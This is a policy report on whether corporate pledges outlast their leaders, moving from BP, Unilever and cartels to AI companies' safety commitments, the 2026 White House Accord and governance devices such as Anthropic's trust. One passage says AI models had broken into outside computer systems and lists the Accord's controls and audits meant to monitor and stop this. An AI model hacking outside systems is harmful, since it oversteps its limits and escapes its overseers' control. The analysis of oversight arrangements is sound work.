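Bernard Looney became chief executive of the oil company BP in February 2020 and that month announced the company's aim to reach net zero by 2050. In August he promised to cut oil and gas output by 40% by 2030 while rapidly expanding renewable energy. Five years later, BP had abandoned the output cut under a different chief executive.

| Date | Chief executive | Oil and gas output planned for 2030, barrels a day | Conditions at the time |
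|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Looney | About 1.6 million (a 40% cut) | Pandemic and low oil prices |
| February 2023 | Looney | 2 million (a 25% cut) | Record profit for 2022 |
| February 2025 | Murray Auchincloss | 2.3 to 2.5 million | Falling profit and an activist investor |

RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports the 40% and 25% cuts, and Argus Media's *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025) gives the later targets in barrels. If 2 million barrels a day was a 25% cut, the starting point was about 2.67 million, and a 40% cut would have left 1.6 million. Planned output for 2030 therefore rose by about 400,000 barrels a day under Looney and, using the middle of the new range, by about the same amount under Auchincloss, so about half of the retreat happened while Looney, who made the pledge, was still in charge.

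Looney left in September 2023. BP dismissed him over his personal conduct, not its strategy, according to Morningstar's *BP to Slash Green Spending and Lift Oil and Gas Investment*. His replacement was Auchincloss, the finance director, who had helped to run the green strategy. When his appointment became permanent in January 2024, Auchincloss said the strategy would not change. Thirteen months later, he cut planned investment in the energy transition by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, and raised oil and gas spending to $10 billion a year.

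BP's profits had fallen sharply in between, giving shareholders reason to complain. Fortune (2025) reports a profit after tax of $381 million in 2024, down from $15.2 billion in 2023. Riviera, a shipping news service, reports $8.9 billion for 2024, a drop of more than a third. The smaller figure includes write-downs and other one-off items, so the larger one better describes the underlying business.

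The American investment firm Elliott had also built a 5% stake in BP, and Hart Energy reports that the news increased the pressure on the company to change course. Elliott may have made the 2025 cuts deeper or faster, but BP had already announced in 2024, before the stake became public, that it would significantly reduce its renewables spending.

BP weakened the pledge in 2023 after a year of record profit and again in 2025 after a poor one, so profit alone does not explain the pattern. In both years, oil and gas looked more rewarding than they had in 2020. Auchincloss blamed the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and a shift in market and government attitudes, and said BP had gone "too far, too fast".

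Equinor, Norway's state-controlled oil company, also scaled back its renewable energy plans, but without a change of chief executive. Anders Opedal had run the company since November 2020 and had set its renewable energy goals himself. In February 2025, the same month as BP's reset, he halved planned spending on renewables and lowered the 2030 capacity target. The change of leader probably made BP's reversal easier to announce, but Looney would have faced the same prices and shareholders if he had stayed.

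### Unilever after Paul Polman

Paul Polman ran Unilever, the maker of Dove soap and Hellmann's mayonnaise, from 2009 to the end of 2018. His Sustainable Living Plan of 2010 promised that by 2020 Unilever would help more than a billion people improve their health and halve the environmental footprint of making and using its products. Polman himself later moved the footprint goal to 2030.

In February 2017 Kraft Heinz tried to buy Unilever for $143 billion. Unilever refused. Polman then promised investors an operating margin of 20% by 2020, a €5 billion share buyback and the sale of the margarine business, but he kept the Sustainable Living Plan.

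Alan Jope, a long-serving Unilever manager, succeeded him in January 2019 and added pledges of his own. That year he promised to halve the company's use of new plastic by 2025. He later set a goal of net zero emissions by 2039 and promised that everyone who directly supplied the company would earn a living wage by 2030. Unilever reported that the old plan's health programmes had reached 1.3 billion people by 2020.

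Unilever's underlying operating margin then fell from 19.1% in 2019 to 16.1% in 2022. In January 2022 the fund manager Terry Smith publicly accused the management of being obsessed with its sustainability image, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz joined the board that July. Jope announced his retirement in September.

His successor, Hein Schumacher, joined from a Dutch dairy company in July 2023. In April 2024 Unilever replaced the plastic target with a 30% reduction by 2026 and narrowed the living wage promise to suppliers representing half of its spending. It kept the 2039 goal.

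| Episode | New chief executive | Pressure on profits or from investors | What happened to the pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraft Heinz bid, 2017 | No | High | Polman kept them |
| Jope replaces Polman, 2019 | Yes | Lower | Jope kept and extended them |
| Schumacher replaces Jope, 2023 | Yes | High | Schumacher weakened several |

Unilever cut back its pledges only when a new leader and financial pressure coincided. Three episodes at one company can't establish a rule, and BP weakened its pledge in 2023 without a change of chief executive. Unilever's plastic target was also due in 2025 and well out of reach, so Jope might have had to revise it had he stayed.

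Schumacher weakened Jope's promises, not Polman's. Polman's plan had mostly ended by 2020, and the targets that replaced it lasted about three to five years.

### How long cartels last

Pledges like BP's involve one company. An agreement among AI companies would also have to last despite each company's temptation to leave the burden to the others. The best-documented agreements of this kind are cartels, in which rival companies agree, usually in secret and illegally, to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers.

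*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed the evidence on cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average. Many broke up within a year, many others lasted between five and ten, and some lasted for decades. Many economists once expected cartels to collapse quickly because each member profits by undercutting the rest. Cheating did end some of them, but entry by new competitors and difficulty renegotiating terms as conditions changed were more common causes.

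Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, separated cartels that the authorities broke up from those that failed for internal reasons. The 81 international cartels in their sample, all convicted since 1990, lasted 8.1 years on average. They were active for 654 years in total, which allows a rough estimate of the yearly rate at which cartels ended from each cause.

| Endings counted | Number | Yearly loss rate | Would survive 8 years at that rate |
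|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81 | 12.4% | 35% |
| Failures from within, including a member's voluntary confession | 32 | 4.9% | 67% |
| The same, without the confessions | 15 | 2.3% | 83% |

The authorities offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses. Under a lawful agreement, some of the members that confessed would have stayed, while others would probably have left anyway. When the French company Rhône-Poulenc was in trouble over vitamins, it confessed to a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, which Monsanto had undermined by refusing to join. It did not mention another cartel whose two members controlled the whole market. If a lawful agreement were otherwise like a cartel, its loss rate might therefore lie between the two lower figures.

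These rates cover only cartels that prosecutors caught. Very short ones may never attract attention, which would make cartels seem to last longer than they do, while the most successful may never be caught. End dates are uncertain too. Members of a cartel in organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics, later disagreed about whether it had ended around 1992 and restarted or had only gone through a bad period.

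### Cartels and changes of chief executive

The typical cartel must have lasted through several changes of chief executive. The 81 cartels had about seven members each. If 10.5% of member companies changed chief executive every year, a seven-member cartel would go through about six changes in eight years.

The true number may be somewhat lower, because price-fixing companies seem to avoid changing chief executives. Artiga González and colleagues compared 218 US companies accused of price fixing between 1986 and 2010 with 721 others of similar size in the same industries. The accused companies replaced their chief executives less often, though the result barely met the loosest usual standard of statistical significance. They were also more likely to promote from within, and more of their senior managers owed their jobs to the current chief executive. A newcomer might report the conspiracy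 or refuse to continue it.

Giebel and colleagues studied the personalities of chief executives at about 3,000 listed US companies, 76 of which were convicted of taking part in cartels. They classed chief executives as overconfident if they held valuable share options until the final year, when a cautious person would have cashed them in earlier. Cartels with at least one overconfident chief executive lasted 10 years on average, compared with 7.8 years for the others. These cartels were 37% less likely to break up at any given time, or 15% less likely after the researchers allowed for industry, year and company characteristics.

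Companies that forced out an overconfident chief executive became less likely to be in a cartel afterwards, especially if the successor was not overconfident. This suggests that a promise between rivals can depend on one person's beliefs about risk, as BP's and Unilever's pledges partly did.

Some of the effect may be reverse causation, since a board may dismiss a chief executive because investigators are closing in on the cartel. But boards do not often dismiss chief executives over collusion. Only 4% of chief executives at companies that the European Commission convicted between 1998 and 2020 lost their jobs explicitly because of it, although the share was 30% among those indicted in US cases.

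Cartels also protect themselves by having top executives set the policy and leaving the regular monitoring and bargaining to lower-level managers. When a chief executive leaves, those managers still know their counterparts at the other firms and have already scheduled their next meeting.

### Lessons for a lawful safety agreement

About 80% of the cartels in the 2011 study exchanged sales or price information to check on one another. Cartonboard makers sent their figures to Fides, a Zurich firm that combined them and returned only the totals. AI companies could report safety test results or computing use to an outside body in the same way, without revealing secrets to rivals. Monitoring had no measurable effect on how long the cartels in the study lasted, perhaps because nearly all of them did it.

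Compensation had a much clearer effect. A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to repay members who sold less than their share. In a vitamin A cartel, a producer that sold more than its share in a year had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such rules had an 86% lower risk of failing from within. Cartels that punished cheats had about four times the usual risk, probably because punishment is a sign that the members already disagree.

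The repeated game from earlier in this report shows why compensation helps. A leader who gives next year a weight of 0.675 breaks the agreement when the prize for doing so is 9, because keeping it takes a weight of at least 0.75. If the rules make the leader hand over 2 points for breaking it, the prize falls to 7 and the minimum weight to 4/6, or about 0.67, so the same leader just keeps the agreement. AI companies could apply the principle by sharing the cost of testing, or by compensating a company that delays a model for the others' benefit.

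New rivals may be the hardest problem. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel gave up soon afterwards. In the game, if an outsider takes enough business to cut each member's reward for cooperating from 3 to 2, while the prize for breaking the agreement stays at 5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the leader who used to cooperate no longer does. A safety agreement among today's leading AI companies would face the same pressure if a company outside it sold similar models without bearing the costs.

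Financial weakness is another warning sign. Cartels with a member that could not cover its interest payments were about three times as likely to fail from within, since a company close to bankruptcy can't wait for later rewards. An AI company running short of money might be just as unreliable a partner, whoever leads it.

Cartels are a worse guide because they are secret and illegal. They can't write enforceable contracts, and help from a trade association cut their risk of internal failure by 78% but made a raid by the authorities about two and a half times as likely. A lawful agreement could have a permanent office, published rules and independent auditors without that risk. Its members could also ask governments to apply its rules to new entrants, which a cartel can't do. AI companies would still need legal advice, because competition law may forbid rivals to agree to delay products or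 limit output, even for safety.

The larger difference is that cartels make money for their members. The companies that Artiga González and colleagues studied increased their sales 2.3% faster than comparable companies while they were colluding, and their market value 3.3% faster. A new chief executive who inherits a cartel inherits extra profit along with the legal risk. One who inherits a safety agreement may inherit mainly costs, and would be tempted to leave even if every rival was complying. On this point, the evidence from cartels probably makes a safety agreement look more durable than it would be.

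## AI company pledges since 2023, and who dropped them

Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg ran Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta when those companies made their first joint AI safety pledges in 2023, and they still do. Each company has since weakened at least one promise about AI. Other pledges, mostly at smaller companies, faded after the people who sponsored them left. Comparing the two groups is the most direct way to test whether AI companies' pledges end because their leaders change.

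### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including the four above, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first commitment in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* is security testing before release, partly by independent experts. The companies also promised to share information about risks, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a model.

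The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025 did not affect the commitments, because they were a separate document. No federal rules have yet replaced them, so they are still nominally in effect.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions to find out how well companies had kept them. The commitment on research into social risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. The researchers then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a mark only if these showed that the company had done what the question asked.

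OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 marks. Apple scored lowest with 13%, or four marks, but it had joined only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues first reported an average of 53%, then corrected it to 52% in the published version. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that the leading developers set up in 2023, took the top six places with at least 60% each.

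Protecting model weights had the worst results, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, among them Meta and Nvidia.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. Companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reasons to keep their security measures private. The low scores therefore probably understate compliance. The high scores may overstate the effect of the pledge, since OpenAI might have tested its models in the same way without it. Wang and colleagues had no comparable scores from before July 2023, so they could not tell how much the pledge changed what companies did.

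### What companies said when the president changed

After Trump won the 2024 election, the news site FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the promises they had made to Biden. According to its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, only three gave a clear answer. Inflection AI and Scale AI said they would keep their commitments, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce replied in general terms. OpenAI, for instance, said it was committed to working with Trump's administration as it had with Biden's. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and FedScoop quoted no reply from the other seven.

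All three companies that stood by the commitments had scored zero on protecting model weights. OpenAI, which had the highest score, avoided the question. In this small sample, a company's statement about an inherited promise was a poor guide to whether the company was keeping that promise. Companies had a political reason to be vague, because Trump had promised to undo Biden's AI policy and many of them wanted to work with the new government.

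### Pledges that faded after their sponsors left

Two of the 16 companies changed chief executive between making the commitments and the end of the scoring period. Mustafa Suleyman left Inflection AI for Microsoft in March 2024, eight months after the company signed, and took most of the staff with him. Emad Mostaque resigned from Stability AI, which makes image generators, the same month, six months after it signed.

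Both companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but so did nine of the 14 companies that kept their chief executives. Two companies picked at random from the 16 would both have a zero 46% of the time (11/16 × 10/15), so these scores are almost no evidence that the successions did any harm. Stability AI also gave away the weights of many of its models, which left it less to protect.

Under its new chief executive, Sean White, Inflection told FedScoop that its commitments remained in place. In May 2024, two months after Suleyman left, it also joined 15 other companies in making further safety promises at the Seoul summit.

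The more serious change at Inflection was that, after Suleyman left, it turned to selling AI tools to other businesses and stopped competing to build the most powerful models. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company that stops building such models has almost nothing left to do under them, even though it has broken none.

OpenAI's pledge on computing power is a stronger case, because the company abandoned the original plan within days of its sponsors leaving. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. Both leaders resigned in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups.

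Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. If that is right, OpenAI was already neglecting the pledge before the leaders who backed it left, and the neglect was part of why they resigned.

Altman, who had been chief executive when OpenAI made the promise, restated it in August 2024 as at least 20% of computing for safety efforts across the whole company. OpenAI told US senators that this was what it had always meant. The two versions would diverge as OpenAI's computing grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and tripled its supply every year, the original promise would still require only 20 units three years later, less than 1% of the 2,700 it would then have. The later version would require 540 units, but "safety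 efforts" could include routine work such as filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT. OpenAI published no breakdown of its computing at the time, so outsiders could not check whether it kept either version.

### Pledges that the same leaders changed

Google's promise not to build AI weapons lasted longest. Pichai published it in June 2018 in a list of AI uses Google would not pursue, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract. In February 2025 the company removed the list from its AI principles. In a company post explaining the change, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help support national security. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months, all under Pichai.

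In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to develop or release. An April 2025 revision dropped persuasion from the list of tracked risks, on the grounds that other company policies would deal with it. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Altman led the company when both versions were published.

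Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, with Amodei still in charge, Anthropic published version 3, which removed its promise to pause even if competitors did not. The new version separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and added regular public risk reports. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued. The company also argued that tests were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a risk threshold, and that governments had been slow to act.

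| Pledge | Made | Weakened | Was the chief executive the same? | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI weapons | June 2018 | February 2025 | Yes | Global competition and national security |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing for controlling advanced AI | July 2023 | By May 2024 | Yes, but the team's leaders left | The pledge had always covered safety work across the company |
| Anthropic: pause if safety falls behind | September 2023 | February 2026 | Yes | Pausing alone would not help; tests were ambiguous |
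| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | April 2025 | Yes | Rivals might release systems without safeguards |
| Inflection AI and Stability AI: White House commitments | July and September 2023 | Unclear | No | None given |

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, grades AI companies on safety. Reviewers for its July 2026 index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public documents. Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

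The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its views, so the grades warrant some caution. The finding about pauses is easier to trust because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

Those four policies give a rough loss rate. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. By July 2026 the policies had existed for about nine company-years, and all four companies had weakened theirs. That is a rate of at least 45% a year, compared with about 2.7% for violations of military alliances. The comparison is harsh on the companies, because a weakened policy is still a policy and each company had said it would revise its rules as it learned more. Four cases are also too few to give a precise figure. Even at half that rate, fewer than half of such pledges would remain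 unchanged after a four-year presidential term.

### Pledges that held

Most of the 16 companies that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework did so by the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft by then. It promised a final version within three months but didn't deliver it until August. The US government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic have also lasted, though on renegotiated terms.

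Anthropic followed its own policy even when doing so was burdensome. In May 2025 it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with little training make chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards the policy required. About a week earlier, though, it had narrowed the kinds of insider theft those safeguards had to prevent.

Anthropic kept another promise under much heavier pressure. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that the company lift its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei, the chief executive, refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. That same week, also under Amodei, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

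The two promises differ in how much the burden of keeping them depends on other companies. If Anthropic pauses and its rivals do not, it falls behind and the world may be no safer. If it refuses to supply autonomous weapons, it loses a customer but can continue to improve its models. Promises to test, report and exchange information are less of a burden still, and these have mostly lasted. Google's weapons pledge fits this pattern less well, because dropping it gave the company access to military contracts but did little to speed up its research.

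### Does competition end more pledges than succession?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic weakened major pledges with no change of chief executive, and all three referred to competitors or to a global race. About half of BP's retreat from its oil and gas target also took place under the chief executive who had set it. Other AI pledges were lost after their sponsors left, but in no case is it clear that the departure was the cause. Inflection and Stability AI were both struggling to afford to compete when their leaders left, so competition probably helped cause those departures too.

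The count is weak evidence of how dangerous a succession would be, because the leading companies have had hardly any successions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have each gone about 3.4 years since July 2023 without a lasting change of chief executive. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days. At the 10.5% yearly turnover of the US companies in the price-fixing study, four companies would all go that long without a change only about 22% of the time. If new chief executives tended to drop half of the inherited pledges in their first year, the record of these four companies would not show it.

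The effect of competition is also hard to isolate. Every company that has made a pledge since 2023 has faced intense competition, whether or not it kept the pledge. Advanced AI has had no period of weaker competition to compare with, and no companies that made similar promises without this pressure.

Stated reasons are weak evidence as well. A chief executive who wants to drop an expensive promise has an incentive to blame competitors, because that makes the decision sound forced. Anthropic gave other reasons alongside competition, and OpenAI did not mention rivals as a reason for removing persuasion from its tracked risks.

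The change of president may also have mattered. Google withdrew its weapons pledge 15 days after Trump took office, when companies could expect less government criticism for such a move. But OpenAI had already removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, a year before Biden left office, which suggests the industry was moving this way under either president.

Journalists and campaigners watch the largest companies most closely. If a small company's new chief executive quietly stopped honouring a pledge, probably nobody would report it, so the published cases likely undercount the pledges that end because a company changes leaders.

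Competition therefore explains the known cases of dropped pledges better than changes of leadership do. Whether a change of leader at a major AI company would lead to more dropped pledges remains untested.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 came as AI companies were disclosing that their models had broken into outside computer systems. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signers besides Trump as Amodei of Anthropic, Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Brockman is OpenAI's president, not its chief executive.

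The idea for Trump's AI industry pledge came from Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). The dinner was for Xi Jinping, and Zuckerberg later drafted the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

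The signed document bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company must set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into other systems.
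- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that any problems are fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same assessment from outside.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that turning the steps into law might make sense over time, and said they would carry them out either way.

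Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, who stood beside him, called the commitments voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it.

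*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the Accord or had previously promised to. That makes the Accord easier to keep, but it also makes continued testing weak evidence that the Accord is working.

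### From promises to deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump was considering a board of about ten people to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). That puts the deadline in mid-February 2027.

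The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met all six companies. Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) quotes the White House statement that followed. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

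According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, hiring an auditor is much easier than completing an audit, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The statement on board committees is even weaker, because a company that only aims to hold a meeting can fail to hold it without breaking its word.

The Accord's dates make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had none. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be precise, suited to the kind of company making them, and publicly verifiable. The Accord now partly meets the first test. It does badly on the second, because Nvidia, which mainly designs chips, has the same duties as OpenAI. It fails the third, because the auditors report to each company's board and no company has to publish the results.

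### What would remain of the Accord without its signers

Each part of the Accord depends on different people, so a chief executive's departure would damage different parts than Trump's would.

| Provision | If the company's leader left | If Trump left |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Staff would keep running them until a new leader changed the standards, which outsiders might not notice | No direct effect |
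| Internal safety team | The team would remain, but the new leader would set its budget and choose its head | No direct effect |
| External auditor | The auditor would work until the contract ended, and the new leader could choose not to renew it | The company would have less reason to renew |
| Board committee | The committee would remain unless the directors dissolved it | No direct effect |
| Regular meetings on standards | They would probably continue, since other companies would still attend | They could continue without the government |
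| Deadlines and task force | No effect | A new president could abandon both |

Of these provisions, the internal team most resembles OpenAI's group for controlling advanced AI, which shows how little protection a team has if managers withhold its resources. The board committee is the strongest because a chief executive normally can't dissolve it alone. It is weaker at Meta and SpaceX, where Zuckerberg and Musk control the shareholder vote and so can replace directors.

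OpenAI's case is unusual because its signer, Brockman, does not run the company. If he left, Altman would still be in charge and could carry on as before. If Altman left, his successor could use the fact that Altman never personally signed as an excuse to drop the promise. The text commits the companies as well as the individuals, so neither departure would release OpenAI from it.

Trump's departure would most affect what happens outside the companies. His appointees lead the task force, and a president from either party could disband it or let it stop meeting. Because the agreement is only morally binding on its signers, his successor would have no legal duty to press the companies about it. In 2024, only three of 16 companies clearly said they would keep their promises to Biden, which suggests that few would say without being asked whether they were still keeping this agreement.

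Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the task force will now contact the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum belongs to the industry and has already outlasted one administration, so it might also outlast the task force and keep the meetings going after January 2029, although it cannot compel its members to do anything.

In August 2026 the leading developers and the White House also agreed on a separate, voluntary framework for government review of new models, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Because the rules are private, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a later president had dropped them.

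Trump said the signers would be "policing each other", but the Accord gives them few ways to do so. Most cartels shared figures to check on their members, but under the Accord Google and Anthropic would not see each other's audit reports. A new chief executive could cut back the controls without rivals knowing, and rivals who suspected this would have a reason to cut back their own.

Trump's term runs for almost two years after the Accord's January 2027 deadline, long enough for the auditors to deliver several reports and for directors to come to expect them. If companies also published the findings, customers, insurers and investors could come to rely on them, and a new chief executive would find an audit harder to cancel. If only directors see the reports, a new chief executive could end the audits at the next contract renewal and few people would know.

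## Charters, trusts, boards and laws that bind future executives

To bind later executives to a promise, such as the White House Accord's audits, a company has to give someone else power over it. The table ranks the main ways of doing this, roughly from weakest to strongest. The company rows follow the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated.

| Device | Who can undo it | How fast |
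|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The chief executive, unless the board has reserved the decision | The same day |
| Board resolution | A majority of the directors | At the next meeting, or the same day if all agree in writing |
| Board committee | A majority of the directors, unless an outside agreement protects it | The same |
| Public-benefit charter | The board, plus a majority of the shareholders' votes | Days at a closely held company, weeks or months at a listed one |
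| Special share class or trust | Whoever the charter or trust agreement names, often including the holder | Months, or never if the holder refuses |
| Agreement with a state attorney general | The company and the attorney general together, or a court | Months |
| Contract with a government | Both sides together; the government can usually cancel alone | Weeks, or when the contract ends |
| Statute | The legislature, a court or a higher level of government | Months or years |

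The order is only a guide, because a detailed contract may constrain a new chief executive more than a vague statute does.

### Policies, resolutions and committees

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is better protected than most published policies because the board must approve changes after consulting the company's trust. The February 2026 version still dropped the promise to pause. The trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until that April, so this is weak evidence of what a board chosen mainly by the trust would do.

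A board resolution or committee takes a decision away from the chief executive but leaves it with the directors, who can later reverse it. OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a member. Four months later the board removed him from the committee and made Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, its chair. The board could have weakened the committee just as quickly.

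### Public-benefit charters

An ordinary company's directors answer to its shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, they must also consider a public purpose written into the charter and the people the company's conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

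A new chief executive inherits that purpose, but few people can enforce it. Delaware lets only shareholders, not customers or the general public, sue over how directors balance the three interests. Those shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Courts also defer to directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

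A company can easily drop benefit corporation status if the same people control its board and its votes. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had given up the status by May 2024. The public found out more than a year later, when CNBC reported it. Delaware used to require two thirds of the votes for such a change, but since 2020 a majority has been enough.

### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

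Some founders keep control by holding shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has about 61% of the votes, because nearly all of his shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. Elon Musk also holds most of the votes at SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

A founder's power to replace directors postpones succession. Most chief executives leave within ten years, but Zuckerberg has run Meta since 2004 and Musk has run SpaceX since 2002. If the directors of either company dismissed its founder, he could replace them and return.

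Zuckerberg's voting power means that nothing inside Meta binds him. He can change a policy, have the charter amended or replace the members of a safety committee, so his control protects a pledge only while he wants to keep it.

Succession may be abrupt when it comes. Meta warns investors that if Zuckerberg dies, his shares will go to the people or organisations he has designated, so control of the company could pass in a day to somebody the board did not choose. Sumner Redstone, who controlled about 80% of the votes at the media company Viacom, kept them into his nineties. In 2016 a dispute over his mental capacity became a fight for control, and within months his holding company had replaced five directors and the chief executive had left.

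Alphabet, Google's parent, had a smoother handover. Larry Page and Sergey Brin stopped running it in December 2019 but kept a majority of the votes, so the new chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answered to the same owners. Google still dropped its promise not to build AI weapons.

### Anthropic's two centres of control

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 combined founder control with a trust. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also cites the New York Times as a model, where a family trust elects about 70% of the directors. Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them.

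| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost nothing |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

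Classes F, T and E carry votes but no right to profits. Four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If the founders cannot reach a majority, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. Selling more Class A stock does not dilute the 50.1% (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

The trust has places for five trustees, who may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The company states that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with it. Trustees serve one-year terms. The founders helped to choose the first group. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that the founders' involvement could either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

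The trustees elect four of the seven directors, and the founders' share normally decides the other three. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If a new chief executive wanted to abandon the company's safety tests, the trustees could advise against it but not forbid it. They could replace any of their four directors who supported the plan, and the new majority could then order the tests to continue or dismiss the chief executive. This might take only a few weeks, but the trustees would first have to find out about the plan and be willing to act.

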